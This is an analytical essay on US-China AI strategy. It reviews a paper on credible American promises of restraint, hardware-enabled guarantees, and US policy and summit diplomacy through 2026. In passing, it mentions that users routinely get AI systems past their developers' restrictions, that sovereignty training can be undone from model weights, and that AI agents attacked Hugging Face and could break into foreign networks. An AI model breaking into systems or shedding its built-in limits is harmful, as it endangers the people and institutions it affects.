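China's current government is unlikely to accept an agreement unless it expects to stay in power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper published in February 2026, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could convince a rival that it would be safe even if AI gave America a decisive strategic advantage. Patell works at GovAI and Guest at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both of which study AI governance.

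Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival. Under their strategy, the United States would commit to never trampling its rivals, however easy that became. It could still keep its lead and grow much richer than its rivals, so it would give up less than if it shared the technology or stopped at an agreed level of AI.

Experts dispute whether AI could ever provide a decisive advantage, and Patell and Guest don't assume that it could. They worry that a rival might believe AI could provide one and start a preventive war. They argue that restraint is not a concession to China, because such a war would be extremely costly for the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

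Rivals may fear being trampled by the United States even though companies own American AI. The government already buys AI from these companies for military use, and rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the state anyway. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

### Two reasons to doubt the promise

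Patell and Guest identify two obstacles, both versions of the commitment problem. They call one the power shift problem. China can observe how the United States behaves now, while other countries can still hurt it, but that is weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Penalties could also stop working, because a sum that would deter any president today might be trivial once AI had made the economy many times larger.

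The other obstacle is the type shift problem. Game theorists call a government's hidden preferences its "type", and their models usually assume that it stays fixed. But governments change their minds and lose elections. Patell and Guest add that a rival may expect a government to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so an official's record is little evidence of how they would use it.

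They work out how much of this risk a rival could tolerate. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, and *V*<sub>B</sub> what the rival would lose if the leader trampled it. The rival refrains from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

In the invented example near the beginning, an attack leaves the rival with 0.3 of the stakes instead of 0.5, so *c* is 0.2. Trampling leaves it with 0.05, so *V*<sub>B</sub> is 0.45. The rival attacks if *p* is above about 44 percent. The threshold was the same earlier, but there it applied to the chance that the leader would gain the advantage at all. Here the rival assumes the leader will gain it and is uncertain only about whether the leader will stay friendly.

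### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can promise restraint, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, meaning promises that cost the leader something. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier applied the idea to AI, with case studies of military autonomy, democratic values in AI and companies' releases of language models. Patell and Guest apply it to a leader that may soon be too strong for others to punish. They consider four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

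| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the payment back | A deposit held by a third party |

The troops and the base are standard examples of how states show they are willing to fight. It is harder for a state to show that it won't fight, as the models in the paper's appendices demonstrate.

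In these models the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. An aggressive leader would gain *V*<sub>D</sub> by using it, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

Suppose the leader would lose 3 in a war, and an aggressive leader would gain 4 by trampling. A restrained leader would spend up to 3 on a sunk cost if that prevented the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 7, because preventing the war would also give it the chance to gain 4. An aggressive leader will therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it. The payment also doesn't affect what the leader does later, because the money is gone either way. An installment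 cost fails for the same reason. Maintaining an expensive symbol of friendship for twenty years proves very little if the leader would pay for it whether or not it kept the peace.

Tying hands can work, because the leader pays only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is *m*, an aggressive leader keeps the promise when

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*

A penalty of 2 wouldn't stop a leader that gains 4 by trampling, but a penalty of 5 would. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of leader it faced, since both kinds would make the promise, but with a large enough penalty it wouldn't need to know. An aggressive leader would reveal itself by refusing to promise only in the rather strange case where the penalty in this example was at least 7 and the leader thought leaving its advantage unused was at least as bad as a war, perhaps because the rival might then catch up.

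A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments' disapproval might not matter either, because a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have some disadvantage, because ruling the world as a tyrant may be less attractive than becoming richer than everyone else. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

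Earlier research on coercion found the same difficulty. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so, though a reputation for restraint helps make the assurances believable. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this an "assurance dilemma".

Reducible costs also work only if the leader would lose at least *V*<sub>D</sub> by breaking its word. Their advantage is that the loss is material, so the leader would lose its deposit even if nobody disapproved.

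### What the United States could do soon

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that don't require a major technical breakthrough. They think each would probably be inadequate alone but hope several together might be enough.

Diplomacy is the easiest to start. Regular talks would let American officials repeat the promise as governments change, which helps a little with the type shift problem. Talks could also draw attention to uses of AI that benefit both countries, such as eliminating diseases, and give Washington some idea of whether Beijing believed the promise. But American officials could give the same private assurances even if they planned to break the promise. And if China didn't believe them, Washington might not find out until China attacked.

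The United States could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, and train the systems to follow them. It already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty when it signed the United Nations Charter, and it made the same promise to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972.

That training sometimes fails, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo it. China could read the published specification and still not know what the model in a Pentagon data centre would do. Patell and Guest therefore want government rules requiring agencies to monitor and audit any removal of the sovereignty principles, let as few people as possible use the altered model, and change the specification only through a public process. These rules would make a secret change slower and more embarrassing,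 but a determined president could probably still make one.

A more ambitious version would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling impossible or extremely difficult. Developers could try to build systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them whatever the operator says. Either would completely reassure a rival if it worked and the rival could verify that it did.

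Neither is possible at present. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. China would also need very intrusive inspections to know that the United States had no secret data centres running other models. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent a material or a manufacturing method that people could use to make them. To prevent this, developers might have to stop it from helping with much useful science.

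The guarantee would also have to cover later generations of AI. A system that won't help trample China might help build a successor that will, unless it refuses to work on any successor without the same limits. Developers don't know how to make a rule persist in this way, and doing so might be dangerous. They may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to make much worse principles permanent.

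Chips could enforce some limits on what AI systems can do. A proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add secure processors to AI chips to check or restrict the computations the chips run. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexHEGs could take several years to develop. Even with such limits in place, an AI without any obviously threatening ability could contribute to general research with military uses.

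### Secret weapons and war powers

The weapons most likely to frighten a rival would probably be secret. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs, and for some of them the Secretary of Defense can limit reports to a few senior members and staff of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exemption for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use them only in response to aggression, and bring the official in charge of defence policy into talks with rivals.

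The drawback is that announcing rules for such weapons suggests that the United States expects to have them soon. Patell and Guest think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because the announcement would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage. I'm less sure, because a rival that is already worried may treat it as strong evidence.

The United States could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. But foreign governments might know little about those officials, and the officials could change once they had more power.

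Congress might do more by taking back some control over decisions to start wars. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have often used what they call limited force without asking first. Under the War Powers Resolution, they have to report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that the 60-day limit didn't apply to the bombing of Libya because it didn't count as "hostilities". Donald Trump's administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

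Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before any attack, nuclear or not, that is designed to prevent the victim from retaliating. The wording of the requirement would matter a great deal. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

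Secret operations by the intelligence services are another gap. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees about them in advance, but can instead tell only eight senior members of Congress, or tell the committees afterwards, "in a timely fashion". The law doesn't define "timely", so Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline.

All this assumes that Congress would object, but members might vote for an attack that seemed certain to succeed. A rival would be safer with a debate because it would have some warning, though the warning could also give it a reason to attack first.

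### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

If these measures weren't enough, the United States could consider three much more speculative ones. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to them today, and they aren't certain it should.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it trampled a rival. Extending the invented example above, suppose that breaking the promise gains the United States 4 and that the deposit is worth 5. If the deposit is secure, the United States would lose more than it gains, so it keeps its promise. But a state strong enough to trample China could probably also seize the deposit from the third party. If it would succeed half the time, the expected loss is only 2.5, and breaking the promise gains the United States 1.5 on average.

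If the raid had a 50 percent chance of recovering the deposit, the deposit would have to be worth at least 8. If the chance were 90 percent, it would have to be worth at least 40. Economic growth makes the problem worse. If AI made the American economy grow by 30 percent a year and the gain from dominating other countries grew at the same rate, the gain would rise from 4 to about 55 in ten years. The United States would then need a deposit of about 110, even if the raid had only a 50 percent chance of recovering it.

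Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a president seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover an artefact, even one as important as the Declaration of Independence.

The arrangement also needs a date for returning the deposit. If the date is fixed, an aggressive leader can wait for it. Using computer chips as the deposit might avoid this problem. The United States could keep many of them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A raid would also be harder if the host would destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, because American forces would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment.

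Chips go out of date, so the United States would have to keep replacing them. That may help the rival, since an American decision to stop would give it early warning.

Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on attacking. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed them in 1986, and in their strictest form they could fire only after an enemy had attacked. The closest thing to a precedent is the lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. That lock restrains individual officers, but the government as a whole can still open it.

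A rival would have to be able to confirm that the limits were real and that the United States couldn't remove them. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because otherwise the United States could attack with its other weapons. Shields would also need to detect an attack reliably. American commanders might feed them false data to unlock them, while an enemy might try to hide a real attack to keep them locked.

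A simpler limit, such as disabling a weapon when it crosses a certain border, would be harder to fool because the weapon only has to detect its own location. But a long-range missile that can't enter Chinese airspace can't retaliate against China. These limits would therefore suit interceptors and defensive drones much better than the weapons that deter an attack.

With automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets. In Patell and Guest's example, a switch would cut power to military data centres. They compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

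An enemy could try to disable American forces by faking evidence of an American attack. The United States would want some way to stop a false alarm, but might also use this to stop a real one. The United States could also build new systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such systems could trigger the penalty too, though China would have to find them.

### Why doubt helps

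Most of these difficulties are worst when the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample the rival. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be much less certain. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that Americans would want to use it that way. Restraint then only has to reduce the rival's fear below the point where it would attack.

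In the same example, suppose China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 75 percent chance that America will get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 60 percent. China would refrain from attacking as long as it put its chance of being trampled if America got the advantage at no more than about 74 percent. If China's estimate started at 90 percent, the United States would have to lower it by 16 points. If China were certain that America would get the advantage, the United States would have to lower that estimate by 46 points. Talks, congressional oversight and published rules for AI might be enough for the 16-point reduction.

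The promise may also need to last only a few years, because if China expects to catch up, it needs to be safe only until then. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that an American government with a decisive advantage turns aggressive. The total risk is about 41 percent after five years and 47 percent after six. A rival willing to tolerate a total risk of up to 44 percent could therefore accept the promise if it expected to catch up within five years.

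This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, but the doubts about American capability that make restraint easier could disappear as AI improves. China would then have to rely on American intentions alone, when they mattered most. That is a good reason to start early, while modest measures could still make a difference and neither government has to act quickly.

Promising China survival may also not be enough. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would expect American superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered", meaning that the Communist Party loses power entirely or China is no longer a great power. China could keep its territory and government but still lose its great-power status, and Patell and Guest's promise doesn't clearly rule that out. According to the same paper, China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains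 nearly as good as American AI, whichever country is first. A small gap in AI capability may therefore reassure Beijing more than a promise does.

### Other ways to calm a rival

Two RAND essays from early 2026 also seek stability without threats, but they rely less on the leader's good intentions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and thinks its discoveries would often take years to become useful products or weapons. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will or when the other had to strike.

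Mazarr thinks there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to solve the problem, so he mainly recommends resilience. The United States would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its infrastructure and keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry harder to damage and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

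Resilience would protect the United States from a frightened rival, but it might frighten the rival more. If China can't sabotage the American project, it loses one of its few ways to stop a leader it doesn't trust. Resilience works better if both countries have it, and especially if China's nuclear forces stay safe from American AI.

The word "restraint" has another meaning in American foreign policy. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from January 2026, argues for a restrained America with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to its economy, including its AI industry. This might make the country less threatening, but the essay says little about how to reassure a rival. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, but doesn't address whether China could feel equally safe.

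Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reject reassurance altogether. They write that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use it peacefully. They propose relying on the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed earlier that year, and say states should avoid protecting their own AI in ways that look like drastic escalation. Their advice is nearly the opposite of RAND's.

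Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. The sceptics are right about bare promises, since in Patell and Guest's models an aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one. But a policy of sabotage needs promises too, because a government would give up a dangerous project only if it believed that its rivals would then leave the rest of its AI industry alone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats would push states towards verification, which might eventually provide that assurance.

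### Keeping the balance instead

A rival would not need to trust the leader as much if the leader never gained a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman propose that states agree not to build superintelligence at all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider whether chips could keep countries roughly level while AI continued to improve.

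They distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a sovereignty guarantee, which is close to Patell and Guest's idea of restraint, the leader can move ahead but promises not to threaten other countries, and in particular not to undermine their nuclear deterrents. Under a balance of power guarantee, the leader also promises not to get too far ahead.

The flexHEG processors could support such a balance in several ways. They could check that neither country exceeded an agreed limit on the computing power used to train a model, although better methods would still allow progress within that limit. They could let a country run a rival's model privately on its own chips, with no way for the country to copy the weights or for the rival to withdraw the model. Or they could give each country the power to disable much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie don't expect this power to be used often,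 but it would let the weaker country bargain for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

Patell and Guest expect leading states to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, since it would let them keep nearly all the benefits of their lead. A state that is behind has good reason to refuse. It can ask the leader not to build weapons it can already foresee, such as very advanced missile defences. But by the time AI invents something unexpected, the weaker state might be too far behind to object. It would do better to demand a balance of power early, while its army and economy still give it some influence. China could reasonably respond to Patell and Guest's proposal in the same way.

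The United States would give up a lot by agreeing to a balance. Aarne and Petrie argue that it might still be worthwhile because an open race could end in disaster for everyone. In their model, even a perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe might be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose a state values the existing balance at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If it breaks the agreement first and then has a 75 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff is 1.125 multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. That is less than 1 when the chance of catastrophe is above about 11 percent. If winning is worth 3, however, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed about 56 percent, so the argument is weak for a government that badly wants to win.

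Hardware might also help promises survive a change of government. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that enforce a common set of rules and accept new ones only if all the major participating states sign them electronically. A new American president couldn't cancel the rules alone, as Trump cancelled the Iran agreement. But if one of those states secretly found a way around the protections, it could veto new rules and keep the others bound by the ones it was evading.

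For that reason they think an agreement that only verifies compliance might be more stable. Each country would use the chips to prove what it was doing but could remove the restrictions from its own systems at any time, so a country that cheated would gain less of a head start before the other side responded. With enforced rules, a country that makes its own chips could still leave by producing new ones without the special processors, but this would take long enough for others to react.

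## What United States policy says about the end state

No American government has adopted the promises proposed by Patell and Guest or the chips proposed by Aarne and Petrie. A Chinese official trying to learn what Washington intends to do with its lead would look first at what American officials have published. Since 2021 they have written at length about why the United States must be ahead in AI but very little about what it should do once it is, and what little they have written on that changes from one document to the next.

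### From two generations to as large a lead as possible

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt chaired it. In the commission's *Final Report* of March 2021, he and his vice chairman wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. The commissioners gave one measurable target, staying "two generations ahead" of China in advanced chips. A new generation arrived roughly every two years, so this meant a lead of about four years.

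The commissioners also gave more thought to relations with the losing state than most of their successors did. They proposed regular high-level talks with China on emerging technology. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China for the same commitment. Their plan was mainly to keep the lead, with a small amount of mutual restraint.

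In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Unlike a two-generation lead, this goal has no end point at which a government could decide what to do next. It implies staying ahead indefinitely, though Sullivan didn't say so.

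Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Biden's officials described the controls as narrow, but Gregory Allen of CSIS called them a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). China could easily have read them the same way, since Sullivan had set no limit on the lead he wanted.

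Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its first aim was for the United States to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Biden gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international rules for AI, including guidance on how to deal with competitors. That deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump replaced him.

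A companion document barred American agencies from letting AI remove humans from a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, roughly as the commissioners had suggested in 2021. The commitment is a modest example of self-binding. It was easy to agree on because it limited both countries equally and didn't affect who was ahead.

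### Dominance

Three days after his second inauguration, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order doesn't define dominance or specify how other countries should live with it, so the only course it implies is to keep the lead indefinitely.

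The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, compares AI to the space race, which it says America won. The comparison is awkward because President John Kennedy had set a goal that anyone could check, to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970. The United States stopped flying to the Moon in 1972, and in 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The Action Plan has no equivalent of the Moon landing, and so no point at which the United States and a rival might start to cooperate.

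The plan includes benefit sharing, but not with the rival. It calls for exporting American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", while denying adversaries the most advanced technology. This is close to what O'Keefe and Amodei recommend, except that the members' main duty would be to buy American technology.

The National Security Strategy of late 2025 is harder to reconcile with dominance. The White House wrote that it wanted American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", but also that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself" and sought good relations with other countries without imposing democracy on them. The government's goal of dominating AI without dominating the world may be possible if AI is an ordinary industry, but it makes little sense if AI can provide a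 decisive strategic advantage.

Two Pentagon documents of January 2026 differ just as much. In an AI strategy dated 9 January, Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, told the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two weeks later, the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy said the American goal was "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". It added that peace did not require regime change in Beijing.

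This is the closest any official document comes to a promise of restraint, and it rules out Amodei's original hope of an "eternal 1991". But the sentence is about the military balance in Asia and doesn't mention AI. Patell and Guest would also call it a bare promise, because the Pentagon would lose nothing by breaking it.

That same month, the president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, after which the industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest, and the paper presents evidence that America is leading this time. It was presumably meant to encourage Americans, but Chinese readers know that China fell behind in the first divergence and that Britain then forced it to open its ports in the Opium War.

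### Chips for China

The Trump administration has allowed sales to China of chips that could help it reach superintelligence, which suggests that officials do not believe the first country to get there would control the future. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. In December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 barred military use and limited sales to China to half of what American customers bought. They did not require China to restrict its frontier models.

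By the time Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Trump suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. That is roughly the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

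Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, explained the H20 decision on television in July 2025 by saying that America should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This is a form of benefit sharing meant to make the rival dependent on the leader. Stating that aim publicly worked against it. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

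Washington has also made concessions on export policy to get something unrelated to AI. Under the trade truce of 2025, it agreed to hold off on new technology curbs in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Each side has been disappointed with how the other has carried out the deal. The truce shows that Washington will accept a somewhat smaller lead if it gets enough in return, but it has not yet asked for limits on Chinese AI in such a trade.

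The government may still plan to coerce China later, and could be selling older chips for money while it prepares better ones for itself. But a Chinese planner could reasonably find the sales mildly reassuring, as evidence that Trump doesn't expect a decisive advantage soon or hasn't thought about it much.

Policy towards other countries has been just as inconsistent. On the day it published the Action Plan, the White House ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, because "China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he wanted to put a "tremendous tax" on any that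 tried, but hadn't yet discussed the idea with his staff. Foreign companies could still buy American chips for their own data centres. But a government deciding whether to join America's AI alliance would want to know whether the offer will last.

### "Because we are in the lead"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China, has come closest to explaining what the lead is for. During the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. He said they could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026), and he didn't think they would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead. He also planned to build American practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder.

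In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, above safety or job losses. He repeated that China was willing to talk because America was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

Bessent's reasoning resembles Acheson's, but he is holding talks now, which is an improvement on Acheson's decision to put them off until the West was stronger. On Bessent's theory, though, Washington can't bargain with the lead itself, because giving up any of it would weaken China's reason to talk. The lead is therefore useful only for getting agreements that don't reduce it. Anthropic's paper on 2028, published the same month as the Beijing summit, has the same problem.

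It isn't clear that the theory is true. China also talked to Biden's government in Geneva in 2024, when China was behind, and mostly asked for an end to the export controls. Chinese commentators gave nearly the opposite explanation to Bessent's in July, arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side tells its own public that the other is talking out of weakness, which probably makes the talks easier to hold but concessions harder to make.

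The United States was also taking a tougher line on China around the time of the Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI.

### The September agreement

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent offered to discuss "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", including risks from models that anyone can download, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. The Chinese foreign ministry had just rejected American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". Trump also rejected the calls, saying in Ireland that America was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins",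 according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on the morning of the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed.

The two governments then announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which match almost word for word except that the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept using its own.

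Neither the United States nor China accepted any limit on what it could build. They also didn't define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what each would have to tell the other. Kratsios added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That seems to exclude an international authority like the one the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

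The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network by accident, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

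A hotline helps much less with the commitment problem, because China could believe everything an American official said about this week's incident and still fear what the United States would do with superintelligence in five years. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes any larger agreement harder to reach.

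### Bessent's November speech

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, and said that in trade with China, America wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sullivan had used nearly the same phrase about decoupling in 2023.

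Sharing methods of testing for dangerous behaviour does little to help anyone build a stronger model, but China mainly wants chips.

*U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, gave a warmer account. It reported that Bessent had praised the two presidents' friendship and promised to work for shared prosperity, and it mentioned the dialogue but left out his warning about illusions. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the Chinese ambassador told the same audience that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again could "complement each other". That may be true of trade, but it is harder to see how it applies to AI, where each government wants to be first.

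### Shenzhen

Trump went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit and talked with Xi for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

The new agreement is nominally broader than the one from 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi included the 2024 agreement in the official accounts of their meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from Shenzhen includes the new one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese version, says Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains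 under human control". He could have meant military AI or all AI, and he didn't describe anything as agreed. Nobody has said what counts as a major military action or how either side would check the other's compliance.

Trump said he and Xi would also do "some joint guardrails", but gave no specifics. In an interview, he favored "reasonable" regulation so long as it didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the press conference where he made his threat about data centers, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

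In Shenzhen, the United States did not offer to relax its chip controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department had announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply much of their computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which also reports that Trump had put off tougher limits because he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". The rule exempted companies with headquarters in the United States, including those that Trump threatened to tax four days later.

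Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that, after the meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters, and that competition had nothing to do with keeping a human involved in major operations. The two can be treated separately only while the stakes are modest. If AI let a country disarm its opponent, a rule that a human must approve the attack would do little to reassure the opponent.

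Bessent also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that it was therefore important for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim was wrong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models. If American negotiators believe that claim, they may be slow to use an incident channel that has to work in both directions.

China's published account of the meeting omitted chip controls, the trade truce and rare earths. It reported plans to draft an "action plan" for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both sides had used since May. Analysts quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had done better, because he had kept the talks going without conceding much. That judgement is a little harsh on the Americans, who didn't concede much on AI either. But the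 side that is catching up probably benefits more from extra time, unless American research speeds up enough to widen the gap.

Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. No American official has described the American aim as clearly, and Cui's description fits nearly everything Bessent said in 2026. The policy is coherent for the next year or two, but it requires China to help make an American lead safer and offers China only the added safety in return.

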